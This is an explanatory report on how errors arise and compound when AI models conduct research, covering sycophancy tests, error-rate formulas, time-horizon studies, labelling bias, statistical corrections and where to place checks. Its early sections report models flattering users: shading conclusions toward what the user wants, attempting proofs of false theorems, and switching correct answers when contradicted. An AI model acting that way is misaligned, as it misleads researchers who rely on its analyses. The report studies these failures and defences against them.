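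| Sample too small to tell | 3% (3%) | 13% (7%) | 100% (97%) | 70% (100%) |

The 100% reflects an error that is closer to the opposite of sycophancy, even though the figure looks like extreme flattery. When asked to make a positive case from a study that was too small, the model mostly declined to claim an effect. It instead called the result a credible finding of no effect, which the data could not support either and which was the reverse of what the user wanted.

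The sycophancy in the table is clearest when the instructions asked for harsh criticism. Those instructions produced 52 of the 88 wrong conclusions, including 29 of 30 responses that cast doubt on a real effect by pointing to the sample size or to results that seemed too uniform. Balani and Panda say that two combinations account for nearly all the factual errors, but harsh criticism of the small study produced another 21. Researchers often ask for a brutal critique to avoid flattery, but a team that did so with this model could have wrongly dismissed a real benefit of walking.

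Tone shifted much more often than facts did, and a slanted tone can mislead a reader who never looks at the numbers. How often it misleads is less certain. A separate judging prompt, used to detect reports more positive than the data allowed, flagged only 5 of the 480 responses, even though the tone judge marked 90% of the positive cases for "no effect" as slanted. The two prompts evidently set different standards. The test also used only one model and one summary for each kind of result, so each group of 30 responses repeats one example and is not a sample of 30 studies.

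### What makes a model yield

The model in Balani and Panda's test never gave a wrong conclusion when the summary itself showed that another factor explained the effect. Asher and colleagues likewise saw the least inflation in the studies that left the least room for choice in the analysis. Models seem to yield most to what the user wants when the evidence is inconclusive or when they cannot work out the answer.

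Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of how often models bend their reasoning toward what the user wants. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) altered problems from 2025 competitions into 501 plausible but false statements and asked models to prove them. It counted a response as sycophantic if the model offered a proof without identifying the flaw. GPT-5 did so 28.5% of the time and DeepSeek V3.1 70.1%. On problems that called for a proof, GPT-5's rate was 21% when it could solve the original problem and 47% when it could not.

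These models are now old. The newest one Petrov and colleagues tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 33.1%, compared with 37.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference small enough to be chance. Gemini 3 Pro also solved more of the original problems than GPT-5 but accepted the false statements at least as often, so greater ability alone does not remove the problem. Current models can solve much harder mathematics and would probably accept fewer of these false statements, but they may still accept false statements near the limit of their ability, where researchers are most likely to want help.

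The wording of a request also affects how often a model goes along with the user. Petrov and colleagues found that even a small model, Qwen3-4B, tried to prove more than half of the false statements when asked for a proof, but could disprove the great majority of them when asked to do that instead. The UK's AI Security Institute presented the same content to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 either as a question or as something the user asserted or believed. Sycophancy was close to zero for questions and 24 percentage points higher for statements. Asking "Does walking lower blood pressure at 24 weeks?" is therefore safer than asserting that it does and asking for evidence.

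Long agent runs may give a user's view more chances to influence the model's answers. Jittham (2026, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*) asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, and then questioned their answers. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of the answers. When the user contradicted the model, 15.5% to 34% changed, and about three times as many went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Having the model list reasons on both sides before answering again did less damage than contradiction.

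Two results in that study do not match its other figures. Jittham reports that contradiction raised the share of reviews judged genuine by 12.8 points on average, but the figures for the six models average 11.2. Accuracy fell by a reported 6.3 points, but the changed answers imply a fall of about 13. The models are also old and had no tools or data to analyse, so the study tested conversation rather than research agents. An agent that can rerun its code could check an objection before accepting it, but Jittham did not test whether agents do this.

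## How small error rates build up along a pipeline

How often the finished report will be wrong depends on the error rate at each step, the number of steps, and whether errors at different steps occur separately or together.

### The chance of an error-free report

Suppose a pipeline has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability p, and an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each step then goes right with probability 1 − p, and all n go right with probability

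P(no error) = (1 − p)^n

If the steps have different error rates, the answer is the product of each step's own chance of going right.

The final report of the invented review contains 200 factual claims. If each has a 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that all 200 are true is 0.999^200, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of at least one false claim. To reduce that chance to 5%, the team would need an error rate of about 0.026%, or one false claim in 3,900.

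*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to argue that better models alone cannot make long workflows reliable. A model that gets 99% of steps right completes 10 steps without error 90.4% of the time, 100 steps 36.6% of the time and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time. Patel and colleagues, who work for the AI company Lyzr, propose having several models vote on each step. But their figures also show how much a better model helps, since increasing accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate over 100 steps from 36.6% to 90.5%.

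### When the formula misleads

The formula gives every error equal weight. Suppose 10 of the 200 claims state the review's main findings and the rest give details, such as where each trial took place. At an error rate of 0.1% per claim, the chance that any of the 10 is false is only about 1%. In data extraction, a perfect result isn't a realistic aim. If each value has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 800 are right is about one in ten million, but the pooled result may still be close to correct because errors in random directions partly cancel.

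Later steps can also correct earlier ones. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, passed multiple-choice questions through three models in turn. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviewed the result. On programming questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% alone. If three steps with that accuracy all had to go right, only 33% of the final answers would be correct, but a chain of three GPT-4o agents scored 73%. The chain scored 89% with a structured handoff, which checked each answer and passed it on in a consistent format.

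Barrak calls it repair when a later stage corrects a wrong answer and harm when it makes a right answer wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% alone on the same questions, but the score fell to 72% when Claude and then GPT-4o worked on its answers. With the structured handoff, the score returned to 99%. These models are old, and a question with five possible answers is much simpler than a research project. Every stage also saw the original question, so a later model could solve it from scratch.

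An early mistake can instead affect everything that follows. If a badly chosen search query misses a third of the trials, the model can extract, analyse and describe the rest perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Similarly, if 50 of the 200 claims depend on the pooled result, one error in the analysis can make all 50 false. The formula assumes that those 50 errors are independent, which makes the probability of that outcome practically zero.

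### Scattered and clustered errors

Two pipelines can have the same average error rate and very different results. Suppose each writes 100 reports of 200 claims, and 1% of all claims are false. In one pipeline, each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false. In the other, the agent loads the wrong data file in five of the 100 runs. Those five reports contain 40 false claims each, and the rest contain none.

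| | Scattered errors | Clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in 100 reports | about 200 | 200 |
| Reports with no false claims | about 13 | 95 |
| Chance that checking 20 random claims exposes a flawed report | 21% | 99% |

A single fact taken from a random report has a 1% chance of being false with either pipeline. A reader who relies on a report's overall conclusion may prefer scattered errors if one or two false claims rarely change it, since a report with 40 false claims is probably useless. Clustered errors are easy to find in a flawed report, but a team that tries the clustered pipeline on ten reports has a 60% chance of seeing no errors.

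Fabrications seem to cluster. If they occurred independently at the overall rate in the *Lancet* audit, about one reference in 24,000, a paper like the one with 18 invented references would almost never appear. The agent that received an empty sensor file also fabricated several things in a single run.

If errors cluster in the same reports, fewer reports contain any error, so the 18% calculated earlier may be too high. In the extreme case, where a report's 200 claims are either all true or all false, an error rate of 0.1% would mean that one report in 1,000 is entirely false and the rest have no errors.

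### Long tasks and the constant-hazard model

Researchers have applied similar reasoning to long agent runs, whose steps are hard to count. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours, a length called the 50% time horizon. Most of the tasks are software tasks with checkable answers.

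A team that wants 99% success needs to know how much shorter its tasks would have to be. The constant-hazard model gives one answer. It assumes that an agent that hasn't yet failed is equally likely to fail in each further minute of human-equivalent work. With h for the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the compounding formula with each minute as a step. For h = 27 hours, the chance of failure is about 0.043% per minute. The success rate is 90% on tasks of about four hours and 99% on tasks of about 23 minutes (27 hours × log₂(1/0.99)).

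The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model because it was the simplest available and fitted METR's earlier data reasonably well. It also has a plausible mechanism, since a long task is often a series of steps that must all succeed. But Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026 after seeing an analysis by Hamilton (2026). Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k that lets the hazard change:

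P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. With a 27-hour horizon and k = 0.6, success reaches 99% only on tasks of about 1.4 minutes. On tasks longer than the horizon, success is higher than the constant-hazard model predicts, at 22% rather than 8% for a 100-hour task.

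Other analyses are also evidence against a constant hazard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) studied 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks. Under a constant hazard, a model with a 30-minute horizon would succeed on 95% of 2-minute tasks but only 50% of 30-minute ones. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) noted that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy.

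A falling hazard does not prove that an agent becomes more reliable as it works, because the data show only whether it completed tasks of different lengths, not when it went wrong. Suppose a model always succeeds at half of all kinds of task and always fails at the other half, whatever their length. It would score 50% at every length, and the fitted curve would show a steeply falling hazard even though no agent had improved during a run. Choosing shorter tasks would not help the team using that model, but finding out which kinds it can do would help a great deal.

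None of these curves is reliable at 99%. Hamilton reports that the Weibull curve and METR's usual logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. For a person with a 27-hour horizon and k = 0.37, the Weibull formula gives an implausible 99% horizon of about one second. METR found that better results can even lower the curve's estimate. When it changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper.

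METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. In the same note, METR warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that systematic errors in the human completion times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so the true value of the 23-minute horizon could be anywhere between 10 and 54 minutes.

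Horizons may be much shorter in ordinary work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success. Its estimates based on METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted those estimates from scores on a different capability index, which may explain part of the gap. A team should measure reliability on its own tasks and treat the 23-minute figure as an illustration of how quickly acceptable tasks get shorter when the standard is high.

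### How a false number survives a chain of agents

The formulas describe how often an error occurs. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted false numbers in a chain of four agents to study what happens to an error afterwards. A researcher agent copied figures from companies' financial filings, an analyst computed changes and ratios from them, a writer turned the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency.

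Right after the researcher's step, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar then looked for the false numbers in each agent's output. In a chain running Gemini 2.5 Flash, 60.7% of the false numbers reached the final text with no checks, compared with 16.2% when a program checked the figures at every handoff.

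The surviving errors were somewhat clustered. Without checks, 18.6% of the final texts contained no planted number. Each question had received two or three, so only about 11% of the texts would have contained none if the numbers had survived independently.

The errors also became harder to detect as they moved along the chain. In another experiment, GPT-4o mini ran the chain and GPT-4o audited the output without access to the filings. GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the false numbers in the researcher's output but only 50.9% of those in the final text. Even a program that had the correct figures caught fewer at the end (67.1%) than at the start (91.9%).

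In an example from Singh and Pawar, a researcher agent reports a company's costs as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst agent computes an 8.3% increase from the false figure, and the writer agent attributes the increase to supply-chain disruption. The reviewer agent sees that the number, trend and cause are consistent and approves the text. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer has no filing to check the number against.

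A literature review loses information in the same way. If a model records a fall in blood pressure as 2.6 points instead of 6.2, anyone with the trial's paper can see the mistake. But the analysis step receives only the table of extracted values, where 2.6 looks plausible, and the write-up step receives only the pooled result. Nobody can identify the wrong value from an average of 40 trials.

Singh and Pawar call this loss near-irreversible, but it results from what they allowed each agent to see. In Barrak's experiment, later stages had the original question and repaired errors. An agent that can open the trial papers during the write-up can still catch a wrong value if it checks them.

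The 60.7% may not apply to other pipelines, because the models were old, the subject was finance, and a program introduced the errors. A model's own errors may be smaller and harder to notice, or may come with invented details that support them. The figure may also understate the damage, since a false number can affect a trend or explanation in the text even if the writer leaves out the number itself.

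### A biased choice carried through the review

A choice made to please the user can look reasonable at every step, whereas a planted number is plainly wrong. Suppose the researcher tells the model that walking obviously lowers blood pressure. The model then limits the review to trials in which people attended at least 80% of the walks. A plausible justification is that a programme cannot work for people who don't take part.

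Suppose 25 of the 40 eligible trials meet the rule and show an average fall of 5 points. In the other 15, many people gave up, and the average fall is 1 point. If all trials count equally, the average fall across all 40 is 3.5 points, so the rule adds 1.5 points to the estimate before the model extracts any values.

The model then carries out each later step correctly. It copies the values accurately from the 25 papers and calculates the right average. The confidence interval may be narrower than it would be for all 40 trials, because the remaining results are more alike. In the discussion, the model describes the benefit as large and consistent, which is true of the included trials, and recommends walking programmes to people who may well give up. A checker who compares each step with the one before it finds no mistake.

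If the model had instead lost 15 trials at random, the average would typically have moved by only about 0.24 points, in either direction. The inclusion rule moves it by 1.5 points, always upward. Enlarging the review would shrink the random error but not the bias, because the rule would still remove the same kind of trial.

Random and biased errors also add up differently when a model makes several choices. If n choices each shift the estimate by d in a random direction, the total shift is typically about d × √n. If every choice shifts it towards the user's view, the total is d × n. With five choices that each shift the estimate by 0.4 points, the total is typically about 0.9 points in the random case and 2 points in the biased case.

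Miao and colleagues saw a widening gap between agents with opposing beliefs, which suggests that agents can build up bias in this way. A per-step error rate would not have revealed this, since most of the final analyses passed review.

### One model at every stage

Using the same model throughout a pipeline makes shared errors more likely. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) argues that science corrects itself only because the people who produce results and those who check them are largely independent. The two groups have different equipment, training and incentives, so their mistakes tend to differ. If one model forms the hypothesis, runs the analysis and validates the result, its checks share the assumptions that caused any earlier errors.

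Jeannot extends the argument to replication and training. A second AI system with the same architecture may repeat a flawed result and appear to confirm it, which Jeannot calls an echo. If developers then train new models on the published result, it also shapes later hypotheses and experiments, and nobody can point to a single step where the research went wrong.

The essay contains no measurements, and it probably overstates how independent people are of one another. Scientists in one field read the same textbooks and use the same software. Separate review teams can also make the same mistake. For example, Xu and colleagues found that review teams had recorded unreported adverse events as zero.

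Singh and Pawar's data help test the argument. They asked several models to find the planted numbers in the researcher's output without giving them the filings. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 95 of the 346 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 84. If their misses had been independent, the two models would have shared about 23, but they shared 45. Adding DeepSeek to Gemini therefore cut the misses by about half, rather than the three quarters expected if the misses were independent.

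So models from different companies are partly independent. But shared training may not explain all of the overlap. A dollar amount that is 15% too high can look plausible to any person or model that hasn't seen the filing. For such errors, giving the checker the original document would help more than using a different model.

Voting among models depends on the same assumption. If five models each have a 5% error rate and make independent errors, a majority is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. If instead 1% of items mislead all five models and the rest of their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 1.06% of the time, roughly nine times as often. Patel and colleagues base their main calculation on independence and justify it by running models with different random seeds and sampling settings. These can change a model's answer, but two runs of the same model still share everything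 it learned in training.

Mixing models can lower accuracy if some of them are weaker. On the logic questions in Barrak's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.5% alone and 85.2% in a chain of three Gemini agents with a structured handoff, so rechecking its own work barely helped. Chains that combined Gemini with weaker models scored between 80.6% and 83.8%, below Gemini alone. A checker needs to be accurate enough to detect errors and different enough from the first model not to repeat them.

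A team could test the independence objection by planting known errors and counting how many the producer and the checker both miss. If they miss many of the same errors, the checker needs different evidence, such as the trial papers, the raw data or a calculation by ordinary software. Labelling AI-generated results would also let developers exclude unverified ones from later training. For Jeannot, the final check is contact with nature, which in the walking review means blood pressure readings from participants. A new trial could expose an error that every model and reviewer would miss when reading the same 40 papers.

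## How labelling errors change statistical conclusions

Researchers often have a model label thousands of texts and then run a statistical test on the labels. Suppose the people in the walking trials kept diaries, and a team wants to know whether walkers report joint pain more often than the control group. A model labels 10,000 diary entries, 5,000 from each group, as "pain" or "no pain", and the team compares the share labelled "pain" in each group. Individual labels matter only for this comparison. The effect of wrong labels on the result depends on how the errors are split between the two groups, which overall accuracy does not measure.

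### Shrunken differences and false ones

If p is the true share of entries that mention pain, the model will label as "pain" a share of

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the real cases the model finds, and the second is its false alarms. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, the difference between the groups' labelled shares is

q₁ − q₂ = (p₁ − p₂) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

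If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 in each group, the measured difference between the groups is 0.8 times the true difference. If 30% of the walkers' entries and 20% of the control group's mention pain, the labels show 34% and 26%, so a 10-point difference appears as 8 points. The team would need about three-quarters more entries to have the same chance of detecting the difference, but its direction is right. If there were no true difference, the labels would not create one except by chance.

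Now suppose that 20% of entries in both groups mention pain, and the model finds 90% of them in both. Walkers also write about tired legs and steep hills, which the model sometimes mistakes for joint pain, so its specificity is 0.85 for walkers and 0.95 for the control group. The labels show pain in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30% of the walkers' entries and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% of the control group's. In both examples the labels are 90% accurate overall and show an 8-point difference, but the true difference is 10 points in the first example and zero in this one.

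More data makes the false difference more convincing. With 100 entries per group, the difference would usually be too small to rule out chance. With 5,000 per group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6 to 10 points, and the team would report a clear harm that does not exist.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 health records and found that the least accurate of three sets of labels produced the smallest bias. The simulated drug raised the risk of a side effect, with a true regression coefficient of 1.0. Labels that were 85% accurate, with random errors, gave an estimate of 0.62. Labels that were 93.6% accurate gave 0.37 because they missed a quarter of the side effects among treated patients and almost none among the rest. Labels that were 93.8% accurate but missed side effects mainly among untreated patients gave 1.43.

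Real data show the same weakness. Yang and Wang had eight models rescore pupils' essays from a literacy trial. The trial's estimated effect was 0.44 with human graders' scores, but between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44. Yang and Wang also repeated a study that had found that Russian state television credits officials for good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. Labels from two of the eight models gave an estimate in the opposite direction.

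### The LLM-hacking study

These are only two studies. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such errors change a conclusion across 37 social science labelling tasks, such as detecting misinformation or classifying the ideology of party manifestos. The tasks came from 21 datasets, and 18 models produced 13 million labels for them. The paper uses "LLM hacking" to mean any choice of model, prompt or settings that leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it.

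They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than another. They ran every test with human labels and again with model labels. A conclusion counted as wrong if only one of the two tests was significant, or if both were significant in opposite directions.

| Model | Wrong conclusions | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
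| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |

The first column gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant effect in the human labels, so it is not the share of published findings that would be wrong. Larger models did better mainly because they missed and reversed fewer effects, while the false-positive rate hardly changed with model size. Random labels produced false positives only 8% of the time, which suggests that many of the models' errors differed between groups, as in the diary example.

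Accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some models had an F1 score of 93% (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive labels that are correct), but their labels led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Results near the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates approaching 70%. This is partly because a few changed labels can move a borderline result across the threshold, so some of these wrong conclusions reflect a small change in the estimate.

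For 94% of hypotheses with no significant effect in the human labels, a researcher who wanted one could get it by choosing a particular combination of model and prompt. With only the seven best models, the figure was still about 70%.

### What newer models change

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers labelled the same 100 texts per study, using the same written instructions as the models. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

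On the seven tasks where people agreed more, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and all models but the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with people. On the other seven, people averaged 0.28 with each other, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with people. Models disagreed with one another mostly on the texts that divided people. When the instructions for one task were clarified, human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that.

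Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a difference between a model's label and a person's often reflects an ambiguous text or rule rather than an error by the model. This weakens the case for treating every human label in the LLM-hacking study as the truth, although Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which annotators disagreed. It is also relevant to the Russian television study, whose human labels came from crowd workers. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

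But agreement, like accuracy, is an average, so a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make more false positives in one group than in another. Nakamura and colleagues did not test how often model labels change a study's conclusion, so their results do not replace the 31% figure. Their human standard was also modest, since the three coders had no joint training or practice round.

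### Correcting the result with a human-labelled sample

A team can remove the bias without knowing where the model goes wrong. People label a random sample of the items, and the team calculates, for each group,

corrected share = mean model label over all items + mean of (human label − model label) in the sample

with "pain" as 1 and "no pain" as 0. The second term estimates the model's average error and cancels it. Because the sample is random, this estimate is right on average, however large or one-sided the errors are.

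Suppose people label 250 diary entries from each group. Among the walkers' entries, the model will typically have marked 75 as "pain" and people 50, so the correction is −10 percentage points. In the control group, the figures are 55 and 50, so the correction is −2 points. Both corrected shares are 20%, and the false difference disappears.

The cost is precision. The variance of a corrected share is approximately

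variance of (human − model) / n + variance of model labels / N

where n is the number of human labels and N the number of items. N is large, so the first term dominates.

| Method | Expected difference | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 8 points | ±1.7 |
| Human labels alone, 250 per group | 0 points | ±7.0 |
| Model labels with correction | 0 points | ±5.7 |

The corrected interval is more than three times as wide as the uncorrected one, but the uncorrected interval was centred on the wrong value. Using only human labels, the team would need about 380 per group to match the corrected interval's precision.

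*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this correction into a general method that also covers medians and regression coefficients. In a study of proteins, detecting an association took 316 human-verified labels with the method and 799 without it. In a study of gene expression, it took 764 instead of 900. These tests used specialised prediction models such as AlphaFold, not chatbots. If the model's labels are very poor, the basic correction can be less precise than using human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore added a weight, chosen from the data, that reduces the influence of unhelpful labels.

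Design-based supervised learning, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, lets the team sample some texts more heavily than others, as long as it knows each text's chance of selection. It gives every text an adjusted label:

adjusted label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / chance of selection

The last term applies only to texts that people labelled. If a text had a 5% chance of being selected for labelling, the model predicted 1 and the human label was 0, its adjusted label is 1 − 1/0.05 = −19. That number is meaningless for the single text, but it represents the errors in about 20 similar texts, and the regression on all the adjusted labels gives correct estimates on average.

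In one test, Egami and colleagues used an older model to estimate how common misinformation was in a set of texts. The model's labels were 78% accurate, and the uncorrected estimate was off by 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals for that estimate contained the true value less than 1% of the time. With 100 human labels, the correction removed the bias, and the intervals contained the true value 96% of the time.

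Several mistakes can defeat the correction:

- **A sample that isn't random.** If people label only the easy entries, the sample understates the model's errors, and no formula can recover the rest.
- **One correction for both groups.** In the diary example, the average correction is −6 points. Applying it to both groups gives 24% and 16%, which leaves the false 8-point difference in place.
- **Wrong human labels.** The method reproduces what the human coders would have found, including any tendency of theirs to mistake tired legs for joint pain.
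- **Reusing the sample.** *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the model's predictions must be independent of the data used for inference. A team that adjusts its prompt until it matches the 250 human labels will underestimate the errors in the other entries.
- **Stopping when the result looks good.** Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the team did not keep adding labels until it got significance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that stay valid when the team checks as it goes.

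Some texts are ambiguous and have no right label to sample. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range for these, first counting every ambiguous text as 0 and then as 1. If 18% of entries clearly mention joint pain and another 6% are ambiguous, the share that mention it lies between 18% and 24%. If both groups have these percentages, the difference between them could be anywhere from −6 to 6 percentage points.

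The correction also fixes only totals. In the invented review, reviewers could use it to estimate how many of the 5,000 records are eligible, but not to identify the eligible ones that the model had rejected. The estimate would also be poor, because a random sample would contain so few eligible records.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says that experts typically need to label 5–10% of the texts. A fixed percentage is a poor guide because precision depends mainly on the number of human labels. Five percent of 1,000 texts is only 50, while 5% of 100,000 is 5,000, which may be far more than the team needs.

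In the LLM-hacking study, Baumann and colleagues found that these correction methods brought false positives down towards the intended 5%, but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the uncorrected method finds more effects by overstating its precision. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone worked best on average and cut wrong conclusions to about 20%. The model labels also came from weaker models, and correction helps more as labels improve. A team with several hundred human labels should still calculate the result from those alone, to see whether the model adds anything.

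### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

A researcher with a human-labelled sample can still p-hack by trying 50 prompts. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, normally limits this. It works badly with a released model, because the researcher can try the prompts in private before registering one.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to use a model that has not been released yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers the prompts, settings, statistical tests and a rule for which future models qualify. The first qualifying model released afterwards produces the result that counts. Research agents, which can search for a significant result much faster than a person, could preregister in the same way.

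Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written (presumably none), and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two days (about half the time). They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next model in 17 of 23 cases (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diets. In their own preregistered run, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared. The median wait from a random date to the next qualifying release is about 10 days.

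The diet result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each test used only 100 pairs of days and counted as a false effect if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. Statistical significance would have required 59%, which only two of the 44 cases reached. If the next model had chosen at random, it would have fallen below 53% about 69% of the time. Much of the apparent protection may therefore be chance results failing to repeat, although a researcher searching for a lucky result would lose it in the same way. Both tasks had only two possible labels, so the rate may differ for more complex work.

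Researchers could still register many plans and report only the successful one, unless the registry makes them all public. Preregistration also doesn't correct an error that models share. If every model mistakes tired legs for joint pain, the next one will reproduce the false 8-point difference, and the result will look more trustworthy because the team registered its plan in advance. A team can guard against both problems by including the random human-labelled sample, and the correction based on it, in the registered plan.

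## Where to place checks and how many errors they catch

A team can use a human-labelled sample to correct a total, but not to find out which of its 800 extracted values are wrong. To find those, it has to check the values themselves. Checks miss some errors and can also introduce errors into correct work.

### When a check helps and when it does harm

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* gives a formula for an imperfect check. If p is the probability that a step is correct before the check, and c, r, f and b are the catch, fix, false-alarm and breakage rates, the probability that the step is correct afterwards is

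p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, a check catches 80% of the errors, and 90% of the caught errors are repaired. Suppose the check also wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and 20% of those become wrong when someone tries to fix them. The probability that a step is right after the check is then 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.72, or 0.9765. The first term covers correct steps that stay correct, and the second covers errors that are caught and repaired. If steps fail independently, checking every step raises the chance of getting ten in a row right from 60% to 79%.

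A check does harm if pfb is greater than (1 − p)cr, because it then breaks more steps than it repairs. A check that used to help can start to do harm when the model improves. If p rises to 0.99, the check above has few errors left to catch and many correct steps to disturb, so adding it lowers ten-step success from 90% to 88%. It breaks even when the model gets 98.6% of steps right. A team that switches to a better model should therefore measure its checks again.

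A catch rate of 80% may be optimistic. In the same paper, the company Leni tested its own business-analysis agent on 397 spreadsheet tasks. The check used ordinary software to recalculate every formula and a small trained model to judge whether the new values fitted the task. It flagged 8 of the 40 wrong spreadsheets, a catch rate of 20%, and the agent repaired 6 of those 8, a fix rate of 75%. The check raised no false alarms on the 357 correct spreadsheets, but it added only 1.5 percentage points to the agent's score. Better prompts and software around the model had added 9.5 points. At the measured rates, ten-step success in the example would rise from 60% to only about 65%.

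The recalculation was probably reliable. The weak step seems to have been judging whether a correctly calculated value was the one the task called for, although Leni has not yet sorted the 32 missed errors by cause.

### Checking at the end or at each handoff

Singh and Pawar planted false numbers in a chain of four agents and compared running the same check only at the end with running it at each handoff. With no check, 60.7% of the false numbers survived. Nearly as many, 58.4%, survived the end check, but only 16.2% survived the handoff checks. The share of reports without any planted number was 20% with the end check and 69% with the handoff checks.

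This comparison exaggerates the importance of timing. The end check could flag a false number, but no agent came after it to correct it, so its fix rate was zero. In the other experiment, a program with the correct figures still caught 67% of the planted numbers in the final text. An end check that sent the report back for correction could have removed many of them.

The handoff check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the planted numbers, the check after the second caught 51.7%, and the check after the third caught 10.7%. Together they caught 76.9%, only 1.5 points more than the first check alone. Singh and Pawar conclude that a team with a limited budget should check the first handoff. In the walking review, that means comparing the extracted values with the trial papers before anyone pools them.

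But Singh and Pawar planted every false number right after the first step. In a real pipeline, the analysis and write-up also introduce errors, and a check on the extracted values comes too early to catch those.

The handoff checks also made the reports less internally consistent, with an average rating of 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 with the end check. Only 1 of 266 interventions challenged a correct value, so false alarms were not the cause. But in 87 of them, the next agent removed the false number without adding the correct one. A gap is usually better than a false number because readers can see it, but explicitly passing on the correct value would avoid both.

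### Tracing a number to its source

Singh and Pawar's check had a list of correct figures to compare against, but a checker of an agent's paper has only the agent's own files. Most of the unsupported numbers in such papers are real results attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run, so a program that only searches the files for each value catches few of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that such a program accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample.

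Their claim-to-evidence checker works in four steps:

1. It takes each number in the paper along with the surrounding text, or with the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every entry with that value in the result files, ignoring the agent's own prose and code.
3. It scores how many words the claim shares with the entry's label and file name.
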